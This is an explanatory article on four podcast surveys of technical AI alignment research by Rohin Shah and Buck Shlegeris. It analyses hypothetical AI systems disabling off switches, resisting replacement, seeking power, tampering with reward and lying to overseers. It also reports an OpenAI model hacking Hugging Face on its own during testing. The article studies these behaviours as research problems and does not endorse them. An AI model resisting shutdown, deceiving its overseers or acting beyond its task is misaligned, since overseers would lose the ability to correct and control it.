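# Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris on the AI Alignment Podcast: surveys of technical alignment research, 2019 to 2021

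## The interviews, the speakers and the field they described

AI alignment is the branch of AI research aimed at making systems do what their designers or users want. Between April 2019 and November 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released four long podcast episodes about the technical side of the field. Rohin Shah, a computer scientist, was a guest on all four, and Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, joined him for the third. The conversations cover what the main research groups were trying to do, where they disagreed, and how likely the two guests thought an AI catastrophe was.

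In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, Shah goes through the research groups and their approaches. It came out on 11 April 2019 and runs for 1 hour 17 minutes, according to Metacast's listing for Part 1 (2019). In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, he returns to each approach in more depth. It came out on 25 April and runs for 1 hour 7 minutes, according to Metacast's listing for Part 2 (2019). The joint episode with Shlegeris came out on 15 April 2020 and is the longest at 2 hours 21 minutes, according to Metacast's listing for the joint episode (2020). The last episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), came out on 2 November 2021 and lasts about two hours. The Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement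 Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018) preceded all four. It is a December 2018 interview on one technique, inferring a person's goals from their behaviour.

Lucas Perry hosted every episode for the institute. Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, until 2020 and a research scientist at DeepMind by the last interview, as CHAI's *Rohin Shah* also records. He now leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, according to a 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks.) The company's essay site, the DeepMind Institute, carries an essay he wrote with Anca Dragan, who worked with him at Berkeley. Shlegeris was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known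 for theoretical work on AI risk. He is now chief executive of Redwood Research, an alignment research organisation where he has worked since mid-2021, according to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*.

### What counts as an aligned system

Much of the research in the interviews starts from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an AI system acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. In a video game, it might give one point for each coin collected. Shah thinks of the reward function as a poor user interface. It is better than writing out the behaviour by hand, which nobody can do for a task like recognising images. But anyone who writes a reward function is implicitly claiming to know the best behaviour in every situation the system could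 meet.

A utility function is a more general notion. It gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that scores every available action by multiplying the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adding up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

It then takes the action with the highest score. In Part 1, Shah gives the example of a person who cares only about fetching coffee. If someone offers to change him so that he wants to fetch tea, he will refuse, because he would then fetch tea, which is a failure by his present standards. Shah suggested this could be an advantage, because a designer might use it to keep a system's goals stable while everything else about the system changed. But if the designers got the goal slightly wrong, the system would have the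 same motive to stop them from fixing it.

By 2021 Shah was using "aligned" to describe a system without one kind of failure, in which the system competently pursues something its designers did not intend. A calendar assistant that starts sending unwanted emails in its owner's name would be failing in this way. This kind of failure would not include a system that a terrorist built to plant bombs, however bad the result, because that system does what its designer meant it to do.

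Within this definition, Shah distinguished impact alignment, which concerns what the system actually does, from intent alignment, which concerns what it is trying to do. Suppose an AI system presses a big red button because it believes the button brings happiness and sunshine, but the button launches nuclear weapons. That is a failure of impact alignment but not of intent alignment. Shah said impact alignment is clearly what people care about, but he organised his thinking around intent alignment because it lets researchers study what the system is trying to do separately from whether it is competent enough to do it. Shlegeris had accepted the same focus in 2020, remarking that a system that kills everyone through incompetence is a problem for the people who work on capabilities.

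Shah acknowledged a drawback to the division, which is that nobody has a procedure for examining a piece of code and determining what, if anything, it is "trying" to do. Impact alignment avoids that question because it concerns only behaviour, but it therefore doesn't distinguish a catastrophic mistake from a catastrophic betrayal, which presumably call for different remedies.

In 2019, corrigibility was the idea that most excited Shah. He uses the term for a system that is trying to help its overseer, which includes letting the overseer correct it or switch it off. Such a system can still be wrong. For example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who wanted oranges is corrigible if it really believed the person wanted apples. Corrigibility in this sense is hard to distinguish from intent alignment, and in a written review in 2020 Shah treated it as one way of being intent aligned,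 in which the system tries to keep people in control.

In Part 1, Shah argued for aiming at corrigibility because it looked achievable and, if researchers achieved it, things would probably go well. In Part 2, he added a reason to prefer it to the more obvious goal of a system that actually helps. Knowing that a system will actually help requires knowing that it will never make a serious mistake, and a "no free lunch" theorem rules out that guarantee without some assumption about the environment. Even a system with sensible beliefs can make a mistake in a situation that its past experience did not prepare it for. Shah thought such accidents were probably tolerable. He thought the worst outcomes come from a superintelligent system that applies all its intelligence to a goal of its own, and corrigibility excludes such a system.

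He also relayed a claim by Paul Christiano, then the leading advocate of this approach, that a little corrigibility might achieve a lot. A generally intelligent system that wants to help even somewhat could work out that its user would like to stay in control of resources, be well informed and not be lied to. All of this rests on argument rather than experiment. Christiano's claim also assumes a general intelligence that, as Shah pointed out, no system had in 2019.

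### The map of 2019

Shah began Part 1 with organisations and then switched to approaches, since several groups were working on the same approach and some were working on more than one. The table follows his arrangement by approach. In the table, an impact measure is a penalty meant to stop a system from changing the world, or its own power over the world, too much. Boxing means cutting a system off from the world except through a few chosen channels.

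| Approach | Question it asks | People and groups Shah named |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency | How can an agent reason about a world that contains the agent itself? | MIRI |
| Systems that do what we want | How can a system learn what people want done, and then do it? | CHAI (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Shah himself), DeepMind (Jan Leike), OpenAI |
| Iterated amplification and debate | What training scheme would keep a system corrigible however capable it became? | Paul Christiano, OpenAI; the research group Ought on breaking up hard questions |
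| Limited AI | How can designers rule out catastrophic behaviour without having to specify good behaviour? | Victoria Krakovna (DeepMind) and Alex Turner on impact measures; Jim Babcock and Roman Yampolskiy on boxing |
| Robustness | How can a system that nearly always behaves well be made never to fail badly? | Paul Christiano |
| Interpretability | Why did the system make this decision? | Chris Olah |
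| Comprehensive AI Services | Will advanced AI be a single agent or many narrow services? | Eric Drexler, Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford) |
| Ambitious value learning | Which utility function could a superintelligent system safely maximize? | Stuart Armstrong, Future of Humanity Institute |

These eight approaches have different aims. Amplification, debate and ambitious value learning aim to solve the whole problem. Research on systems that do what we want aims at incremental progress with present techniques, and Shah said that nobody working on it claimed the techniques would scale to superintelligence. Limited AI is meant to give researchers more time. If no system can do anything catastrophic, technological progress can continue, perhaps more slowly, until someone solves the full problem. Robustness and interpretability mostly serve to strengthen the other approaches. Shah grouped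 Comprehensive AI Services with MIRI's work because both try to understand what is coming before anyone proposes a fix. He left most other forecasting out of the technical approaches but included Comprehensive AI Services because it affects which safety research is worth doing.

The map covers only one AI system and one person, with the rest of humanity treated as part of the environment. It leaves out what happens when many groups each build a system aligned with themselves. Shah said that solving the problem for one system and one person would not guarantee a good future, and he suggested calling the larger problem the "beneficial AI" problem.

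The 2019 survey went out of date quickly. It barely covers inner alignment, which drew more attention later. In Part 2 Perry asked what work researchers had done on "inner optimizers", trained systems that run their own search in pursuit of a goal that may differ from the one in training. Shah replied that they had clarified that such systems could exist, and was not sure they had done much more. In 2021 he recalled that inner alignment, the wider topic, had risen to prominence in 2019 when a paper on inner optimizers came out. He had spent much of the year before the 2021 interview thinking about inner alignment.

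### How much weight the interviews can bear

Shah was qualified to survey the field mainly because he had read so much of its research. For about six months from September 2017, he read alignment research for some 20 hours a week on top of his own research, or roughly 500 hours in total. He guessed that between one and ten per cent of people in the field read that broadly, and probably closer to one. Listeners had little to check his account against. When Perry asked where they could find an overview of everything, Shah said the only ones were the podcast itself and a talk he had given at a conference on beneficial AGI in Puerto Rico.

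Shah kept up his reading through the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of new research with his opinions attached. In *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*, Shah (2019) recounts that he sent the first issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. A year later, in the week Part 1 came out, the newsletter had 889 subscribers. By September 2019 it had eight active summarizers and a formal application process, and everyone who helped could be paid, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Every summary went into a public spreadsheet, which Shah recommended in Part 2 as one of the best places to start studying the technical work in depth.

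The newsletter outlasted the interviews by less than a year. The EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* lists more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, but issues had already stopped appearing by then. That July, Shah apologised for the long hiatus in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the audio edition, saying he had been busy and was a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He intended to resume, though not necessarily every week. One more issue followed, number 173, and the audio edition lists nothing after 21 July 2022.

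In the joint 2020 episode, Perry led Shah and Shlegeris through a review Shah had written of alignment research, mainly from 2019 with some from 2018. Shah had selected from around 500 articles and linked to over 300 of them. He tried to describe each in terms its authors would accept, and put his own opinions in italics. The review makes this episode the best documented of the four. The episode also had a second expert who was willing to object. Early on, Shlegeris complained that Shah was setting up the traditional case for AI risk in order to knock it down, and was making the early writers sound more mistaken than they were.

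The review's gaps carried over to the episode. Shah barely touched on interpretability and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) because he had not been following those fields, and he said the same of decision theory. The Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* accordingly describes the conversation as a "non-exhaustive overview". Shah also had little to say about interpretability in Part 2, so the interviews are a weak guide to what that field had achieved.

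He also warned at the start of Part 1 that whatever he said about other organisations would be somewhat wrong, because outsiders usually got CHAI wrong. He declined to comment on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, because he had read perhaps one paper on them and the standard one was on his list of about 300 still to read. He was most cautious about MIRI, which he called "notoriously hard to understand". He thought it quite plausible that MIRI had made progress that he did not know of or had not properly understood, and he could say nothing about one of its two main strands of research because it was unpublished. His account of MIRI's reasons is therefore an outsider's reconstruction, unlike his account of CHAI, which he knew from the inside.

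Perry and Shah later clarified or corrected some of what the guests said in 2020. Perry added a recorded note to the episode explaining that Shah avoids the phrase "tool AI" because he cannot tell which properties people mean by it. In written comments after the release, Shah conceded that he had been confused or unclear about two notions of power while discussing impact measures. He also wrote that he had expressed his view of biosecurity badly. He had cited biotechnology as a risk the world handles reasonably well, but he meant that the lack of any catastrophic accident so far was surprising, not that current precautions were good enough.

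The 2019 transcripts contain mishearings, at least one of which reverses the meaning. In the published text of Part 1, Shah expects iterated amplification and debate to "probably lead to incorrigible behavior". He is explaining which routes to corrigibility he finds promising, so he must have said "corrigible".

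## Arguments from theory: goals, human values and agency

### Coherence and the search for power

At the start of the joint 2020 episode, Shah laid out the traditional case for AI risk, beginning with a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent can rank every outcome, and every gamble over outcomes, in a way that satisfies a few intuitive axioms, then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The axioms rule out circular preferences. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny to swap its apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple, which leaves it with an apple again and three pennies fewer.

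Researchers call these coherence arguments, and the traditional case builds on them. People could not exploit a superintelligent system in this way, so it would look to them like an expected utility maximizer. A maximizer does better at almost any goal if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so it will resist shutdown and seek power. This is dangerous if its goal differs from what people want.

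Shah attacked this reasoning in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any agent at all, and write down its policy, the rule that fixes its action after every possible history of the world. Then define:

U(history, action) = 1 if the policy would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

The agent earns 1 at every step and no other behaviour earns more, so it maximizes the total of U. Shah's example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Over three steps, three twitches earn 3 points, while a robot that breaks off on the second step to seize a power station earns at most 2. The twitching robot is a perfect utility maximizer, and it has no interest in power. Even if someone smashes it with a hammer, there is a utility function for which breaking at that exact moment was ideal. (The hammer case needs a small repair to the formula, because a robot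 that dodged the blow could go on twitching and collect more points. Awarding 0 at every step after the first departure from the policy fixes this.)

The construction works because the utility function is defined over whole histories of the world. In Shlegeris's everyday example, he walks home by an inefficient route each evening, and an observer can't tell whether he is bad at navigation or likes that path. The theorem would constrain behaviour more if utility depended only on snapshots of the world, such as the final balance in a bank account. But the theorem doesn't require that, so anyone who wants to infer power-seeking has to add a premise about what the system cares about.

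Both men had once accepted the inference. Shah said he had believed it for half a year, which was the main reason he wrote the post. Shlegeris said he had been wrong to find it persuasive. They differed on how much the mistake counted against the early writers. Shlegeris defended them. Shah thought they probably had good private reasons but that most of what they wrote down was not good, and he called one well-known talk on why alignment is hard misleading. Shlegeris then agreed that the written arguments seemed flawed, which left little disagreement between them.

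Shah still expected people to build goal-directed systems, because people want things done, but that is an empirical claim about people. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence does push systems in this direction. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour at all, but still finds some pressure towards goal-directedness. For example, a system that pursues a goal part of the time and can modify itself has a reason to remove habits that waste its resources. Training adds to the pressure, since reinforcement learning usually rewards results and so weeds out behaviour that goes round in circles. These are good arguments, and they supply the kind of extra premise that Shah said was missing. Observed behaviour is now relevant too. CBS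 News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model under test hacked the company Hugging Face on its own.

Alex Turner, an impact measures researcher, instead started from the mathematical premise that the system's reward function is typical. Suppose one action switches an agent off for good, while another leads to a junction from which it can reach any of three other end states. If the rewards of all four end states, including shutdown, are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. In three cases out of four, the best one therefore lies beyond the junction, and a far-sighted optimal agent avoids being switched off. Some reward functions still favour twitching or shutdown, but they are a minority. The obvious weakness is that designers and training processes don't draw reward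 functions at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that even a sound theorem of this kind would prove too little. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that this is more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If so, the theory is more useful for predicting the behaviour of a system that could take over than that of a chatbot.

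### Learning what people value

Ambitious value learning aims to give a superintelligent system the right utility function, which is a natural plan if the system is going to have one anyway. The main evidence about human values is what people do. But people make mistakes, so the system needs a way to separate their behaviour into what they want (a utility function) and how they try to get it (a planner).

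The trouble is that behaviour doesn't determine the division. Suppose a woman always chooses coffee over tea. Here are two explanations:

| Explanation | Utility of coffee | Utility of tea | What the planner picks | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner with utility U | 1 | 0 | The highest utility | Coffee |
| Anti-rational planner with utility −U | −1 | 0 | The lowest utility | Coffee |

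An AI system that accepted the second explanation and competently tried to help her would bring her tea every time. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which explanation was right, because the option with the highest U is always the option with the lowest −U, so both explanations predict the same choice in every case. Shah pointed out that infinitely many other pairs also fit her choices.

He compared this to the is-ought problem in philosophy. Training data consists of facts about what *is* the case, while a utility function specifies what the system *ought* to do, and getting from one to the other requires an assumption. Stuart Armstrong, the researcher most associated with ambitious value learning, hoped to use facts about the brain as well as behaviour. If the brain steers towards food it expects to be sweet, that suggests people like sweet things, not that they hate them and plan badly.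 Shah replied that facts about neurons are still facts about what is the case. He didn't think this made the problem hopeless. He wrote after the episode that nobody can deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming that the future resembles the past, and that people are happy to make that assumption.

A designer could also assume that people never make mistakes and that everything they do reflects their values. The system would then imitate people, including their mistakes. That may be safe enough, but the system couldn't do better than people do, and there will be commercial pressure to build systems that can.

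Shlegeris went further. He thought that describing people as utility maximizers was a bad idea that working out the details would not fix. Shah agreed, less confidently, and later guessed there was a 10 per cent chance that the approximation would turn out fine. Both were comfortable with specification learning, where the system learns only what someone wants done in a particular task. Shlegeris expected a human-level system to be about as good at this as a person is. He thought a music enthusiast with a week to study his listening history could probably recommend bands he would like, but he doubted that a philosopher with a week to talk to him could answer hard questions about his preferences.

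He saw two alternatives to ambitious value learning. One is to persuade everyone not to use AI for decisions that depend on large-scale human preferences. The other is to give the system a task that it can only do well by understanding human values, so that it learns them implicitly and nobody has to write them down. In iterated amplification, for example, the task is to answer questions as people would, only faster and more cheaply. Shah compared this to image recognition, where researchers spent years designing visual features by hand until neural networks that learned their own features did far better.

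Shlegeris was not very hopeful about either. Knowing how people would answer questions isn't enough to design a city, because they may not be able to tell from the plans what the city would be like, and their answers may change with how the questions are worded. A system that searched for the plan people were most enthusiastic about could end up with a bad one.

Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a model can understand what people want without anyone specifying it, but weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had the power to act. As Shlegeris had pointed out in 2020, even a system whose only goal was to make paperclips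 would need an excellent understanding of people in order to manipulate them.

In Part 2 of the Future of Life Institute survey, Shah suggested a more modest target: AI systems that learn and follow social norms. People are poor at working out one another's long-term values, but they pick up norms all the time. A norm-following system would at least avoid things that no normal person would do. It would also speed up technological progress, so a society already heading for disaster would probably get there sooner.

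### Uncertainty as a reason to accept shutdown

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot uses a person's demonstration only as data. It infers which reward function the person seems to be maximizing, then maximizes that function itself. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley introduced, treats the person and the robot as players on the same side of a game. Only the person knows the reward function, but both try to maximize it. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. If both play well, the person teaches and the robot learns, even though nobody programmed either behaviour.

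This appears to remove the motive to resist shutdown. Suppose the robot is considering a plan and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Suppose also that the person knows which, and will switch the robot off if the plan is bad. A robot that is switched off produces 0. The robot's options are then:

- disable the switch and carry out the plan: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
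- switch itself off: 0
- propose the plan and leave the switch alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Leaving the switch alone is best, because the person's decision carries information that the robot lacks.

Shah cautioned that a fourth option may beat all of these. The robot could disable the switch, stop the plan, and study people until the reward function is clear. After that it would behave like any other maximizer. He found this less alarming than it sounds if the true reward function is among the candidates and has a reasonable starting probability, because the robot would then end up pursuing the right thing, or something indistinguishable from it. But he thought designers probably couldn't specify the candidates well enough.

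Shlegeris raised a related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned everything that its method can extract from people, it learns nothing new from their attempts to correct it. In the example, if the robot becomes certain that the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by leaving the switch alone, and it loses 10 if the person presses it. Suppose the designers then realise that the robot's method of inferring values is flawed, and want to replace the robot with a system that uses a better method. The robot would expect the replacement to do worse by its own estimate of what people want, so it would have a reason to prevent the change. Uncertainty therefore protects people least when the learning method itself is flawed, which is when the designers most need to step in.

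Shah accepted the objection for an agent that plays the game optimally over a long period. He was less sure that it applied to real systems, because he found it unclear what it would mean for a system to value, for its own sake, whatever its learning process would eventually conclude. He still thought the work was a conceptual advance because it showed that a system working towards someone else's goal need not have the usual motive for self-preservation, even if reward uncertainty turned out to be the wrong way to build such a system.

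### Agents inside their environment

Cooperative games and ordinary reinforcement learning both assume a clean boundary between the agent and the world, like the one between a player and a video game. Embedded agency problems arise when that boundary disappears. In Part 1 of the Future of Life Institute survey, Shah gave the example of a system that trades shares to maximize the number in a bank account. If it is intelligent enough to work out its own situation, it might edit the memory cell that stores the number, or feed itself fake news reports of enormous profits, although its designers had assumed that its inputs would always be real news.

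Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI divided the subject into four problems. Shah illustrated one of them, decision theory, in Part 2 with a version of Newcomb's problem. A being called Omega, which predicts people's choices with 99.999 per cent accuracy, presents you with two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. You can see the $1 million and must decide whether to take one box or both.

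The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already there, so both together contain $1,000 more than the second box alone. Shah thought you should take only the second box, because it contains the million only if you are the kind of agent who would leave the $1,000 behind. On average, such agents leave with about $999,990, while agents who would take both leave with about $1,010 because they almost always find the second box empty. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. The problem matters for embedded agency because Omega, a part of the environment, in effect contains a copy of the agent. The usual method of working out the consequences of each action and choosing the best one assumes that the environment doesn't depend on how the agent makes decisions.

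Another problem is that an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself, though it can hold one of a game like noughts and crosses. AIXI, a well-known mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, avoids this problem only because it isn't part of its environment.

Robust delegation is the problem an agent faces when it builds a smarter successor, or improves itself, and has to decide whether to trust the result. A known obstacle comes from logic, where a sufficiently strong consistent theory can't prove its own consistency, and so can't prove that of a stronger theory either. People face much the same difficulty in trusting an AI system more intelligent than they are.

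The last problem, subsystem alignment, is about agents made of parts that may work against each other. Shah imagined a system in which one part earns reward for predicting the world accurately and another uses those predictions to choose actions. The predictor might learn to mislead the decision-maker into painting everything black, because a black world is easy to predict.

In Part 1, Shah presented MIRI's case for this research, which was that a system far more intelligent than people leaves almost no room for error. MIRI argued that guarantees about such a system need to be close to the strength of a proof, and that getting them requires a theory of intelligence because extrapolating from experiments on weaker systems can't provide them. Shlegeris added that it seems unwise to build a system on plainly false assumptions, such as that an agent can hold beliefs about every state of the world.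 He also thought it good practice to start with the easiest question one is definitely confused about.

Neither guest was convinced that the work would produce useful results in time. Shlegeris called himself "a bad MIRI employee" and said he couldn't quite see how embedded agency would lead to a good alignment strategy. He was more hopeful about understanding optimization in general, because that might let designers program an optimizer directly instead of finding one by training. He compared the task to laying the foundations of mathematics, which a small group of people had managed. Shah replied that many similar projects had probably failed and been forgotten. He doubted that anyone would understand optimization well enough, soon enough, to compete with the systems companies were already building.

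Shah has been right about timing so far. The strongest systems of 2026 come from large-scale training and draw little on any theory of agency. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. Its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left that year to continue independently, and MIRI now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. This is consistent with its original argument, because if safety requires a theory that will not arrive in time, the remaining option is to delay the systems.

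### Limiting a system's impact

An impact penalty applies whatever goal the system has, so it does not require a theory of agency or a full account of human values. Shah described two versions in Part 2.

Relative reachability, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, penalizes a system for closing off options. In the simplest case, the penalty is the share of all possible states that would have been reachable if the system had done nothing, but no longer are. If there are ten states and an action puts two of them out of reach, the penalty is 0.2, and making five others reachable doesn't reduce it. Without the comparison with doing nothing, the system would have a reason to stop people from eating, because once a person eats a sandwich, the states that contain it can never be reached again.

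Turner's attainable utility preservation looks at how well the system could achieve a range of other goals, such as making paperclips or travelling round the world. It penalizes gains as well as losses:

Score(action) = R(action) − λ × average over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the system could achieve goal i after the action or after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shutdown illustrates why the penalty includes gains. A system that disables its off switch closes off no options, so relative reachability does not penalize it. Turner's penalty does, because the system can now achieve almost any goal better than before.

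Suppose that after doing nothing, a system could score 5 at making paperclips and 4 at travelling. If it does its task normally, it earns a reward of 6 and its scores become 5 and 3, an average change of 0.5. If it disables the switch first, it earns a reward of 9 and its scores become 15 and 12, an average change of 9. Doing nothing scores 0.

| Strength of penalty (λ) | Task done normally | Switch disabled first | What the system does |
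|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 8.1 | Disables the switch |
| 1 | 5.5 | 0 | Does the task normally |
| 20 | −4 | −171 | Nothing |

Shlegeris thought that in practice, whatever definition of impact the designers chose, a capable system would either find a way round it or become useless. Shah agreed that a perfect optimizer could evade any formal definition, but thought that grabbing power and running a normal business were different enough that a penalty might separate them. He also had doubts about usefulness, and said in Part 1 that many of the things people want from AI are high-impact. Shlegeris also objected that the existing algorithms assume designers can edit the system's utility function, which nobody can do with a trained neural network. He suggested simply asking people to rate how suspicious a plan looks.

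The argument continued in the comments under the transcript. Turner had defined impact as a change in someone's ability to get what they want. Shah pointed out that nothing surprises a person with perfect beliefs, so by this definition nothing would have any impact on them, and penalizing impact would make no sense. Krakovna replied that Shah was comparing the person's prospects with what they had been a moment earlier, when he should have compared them with what they would have been if the AI system had done nothing. She gave the example of a bus ride on which one passenger steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. Comparing your situation with how it was before the ride counts both harms. To find the first passenger's impact, you have to compare it with a ride on which your wallet is still stolen but nobody steps on your foot.

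Shah answered with an example from traffic. If doing nothing means that other drivers go limp at the wheel, then every driver who stays awake has an enormous impact on you by preventing a pile-up. He preferred to compare events with what the person had expected. Krakovna suggested imagining that the other driver had never left the garage, and noted that expectations are hard to elicit and sometimes contradictory. Shah replied that if the baseline put every driver in the garage, you would feel the impact of never having an empty road. They left the choice of baseline open, but Krakovna persuaded him to put less weight on his original criticism. That criticism took the viewpoint of a person affected by events, whereas a penalty has to measure an AI system's effects on others.

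Turner conceded most of Shlegeris's case in his reply. He had no good explanation of how impact measures would scale to very capable systems, how everyone could be induced to use them, or how they would help if training produced the wrong goal. He worked on them because they kept producing surprising experimental results and a clearer understanding of why agents seek power. That understanding has held up better than the penalty did in this exchange. It led to his theorem about typical reward functions, and Thorstad lists several later theorems that build on it, including one that Krakovna published with a colleague in 2023.

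## Proposals that could be tested: amplification, debate, robustness and interpretability

### Supervising systems that outperform people

An impact penalty might rule out some kinds of harm, but it doesn't help train a system for work that people can't evaluate. In the joint 2020 episode, Shah explained the limits of ordinary human feedback. A system trained by imitation can't surpass the people it learns from, while one trained on human ratings can do so only in ways that the raters recognise.

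Christiano's answer was iterated amplification. It starts with an agent that people already trust, such as a person, and alternates two steps. In distillation, developers train a fast system to imitate the agent, usually with some loss of ability. In amplification, a person takes a hard question, splits it into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the fast system and combines the answers. The combination is slower than the fast system but more capable. In Part 2 of the Future of Life Institute survey, Shah used made-up numbers to show how this could add up:

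| Stage | Capability | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 5 | Slow |
| After distillation | 4 | Fast |
| After amplification | 8 | Slow |
| After a second distillation | 7 | Fast |

If each round gains more capability than it loses, the process can continue to very high levels. The safety argument works like a proof by induction. If the starting agent is corrigible and neither step destroys corrigibility, every later agent is corrigible too. Shah said that nobody knew whether distillation preserves corrigibility. The main reason for hope is that the amplified system is more capable than the one it trains (8 against 7 in the example), so it might be able to give rewards that the weaker system can't easily game.

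Debate has a simpler set-up, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, such as 12 and 15. A human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1, and training adjusts both systems. The premise is that exposing a lie is easier than telling one. Shah thought a superintelligent system could probably lie to him without his noticing, but that this would be much harder if an equally capable opponent with access to the same information was trying to catch it. In that case, both systems do best by being honest.

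Amplification and debate both try to reproduce the result of an enormous tree of human reasoning. The original question is at the top. Below it are the smaller questions that a person would want answered first, and each of these splits again until the questions are easy. If every question splits into ten and this happens six times, the bottom level contains a million questions, too many for anyone to check. In amplification, a person checks one question and the ten answers it depends on. Each round of training adds a level to the tree that the system approximates. In debate, the judge follows a single path of seven questions from top to bottom. The debaters choose the path, and each has a reason to steer it towards the weakest point in the other's case.

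Recursive reward modelling instead works from the bottom up, using AI systems to help people evaluate simple tasks and then progressively harder ones. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, developers might first train AI assistants to summarise plots and comment on the prose, so that nobody has to read every draft.

### Can hard thinking be divided up?

All three methods depend on the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that hard tasks can be broken into small subtasks that a person can solve quickly. Shah's example of a hard test was to give the last problem in a differential geometry textbook to people who don't know the subject. Each person gets ten minutes, so none of them has time to read the book.

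Shah also gave the best-known objection, which is that it is hard to see how to divide a flash of insight into ten-minute pieces. His example was the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who, on hearing a hard problem, reportedly asked himself what kind of answer it should have, saw that it was a continued fraction, and then asked which one. Shah replied that the people in the tree don't have to attack the problem directly. They can spend effort on how to think about it, and the tree may represent thousands of years of work. With that much time, they might discover which intuitions tend to be right and rely on them without knowing why they work.

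Shlegeris accepted only part of this. He had co-written *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the 2018 paper that introduced amplification experiments, and he pointed out that the trained system still has to produce the answer quickly. Training can speed up a process that is huge because it is inefficient, but not a problem that requires searching through an exponential number of possibilities. Shah agreed, and left open whether distillation could capture flashes of intuition.

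Shlegeris gave factored cognition a 30 to 50 per cent chance of basically working. Shah called that reasonable and said he might settle anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent after a day's thought. These are personal guesses, and Shah's range is so wide that it mostly reflects his uncertainty. Both wanted more experiments, and Shlegeris hoped small teams would start competitors to Ought, the organisation studying the question.

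Ought (2020) had published one such experiment three months earlier. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about each review that was either clearly true or clearly false. They supported each claim with quotations and smaller claims, and another expert chose quotations to rebut it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments and used 2,722 judgments.

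Accuracy was 55 per cent when judges saw the bare claim, 65 per cent when they also saw quotations, and 69 per cent when the argument had an extra level of smaller claims. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and under other settings accuracy with the extra level fell as low as 55 per cent. The results also couldn't establish that two levels were better than one, and the hypothesis requires accuracy to keep improving as levels are added.

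One error shows what the sceptics were worried about. The false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear from the whole review but not from any short quotation.

### Debate with human and model judges

Researchers have tested debate more often, and the results depend heavily on what the judge can see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work. In 2022, short debates about a text did not help judges. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. It then did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. When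 nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages, which is easier than helping someone check a difficult argument.

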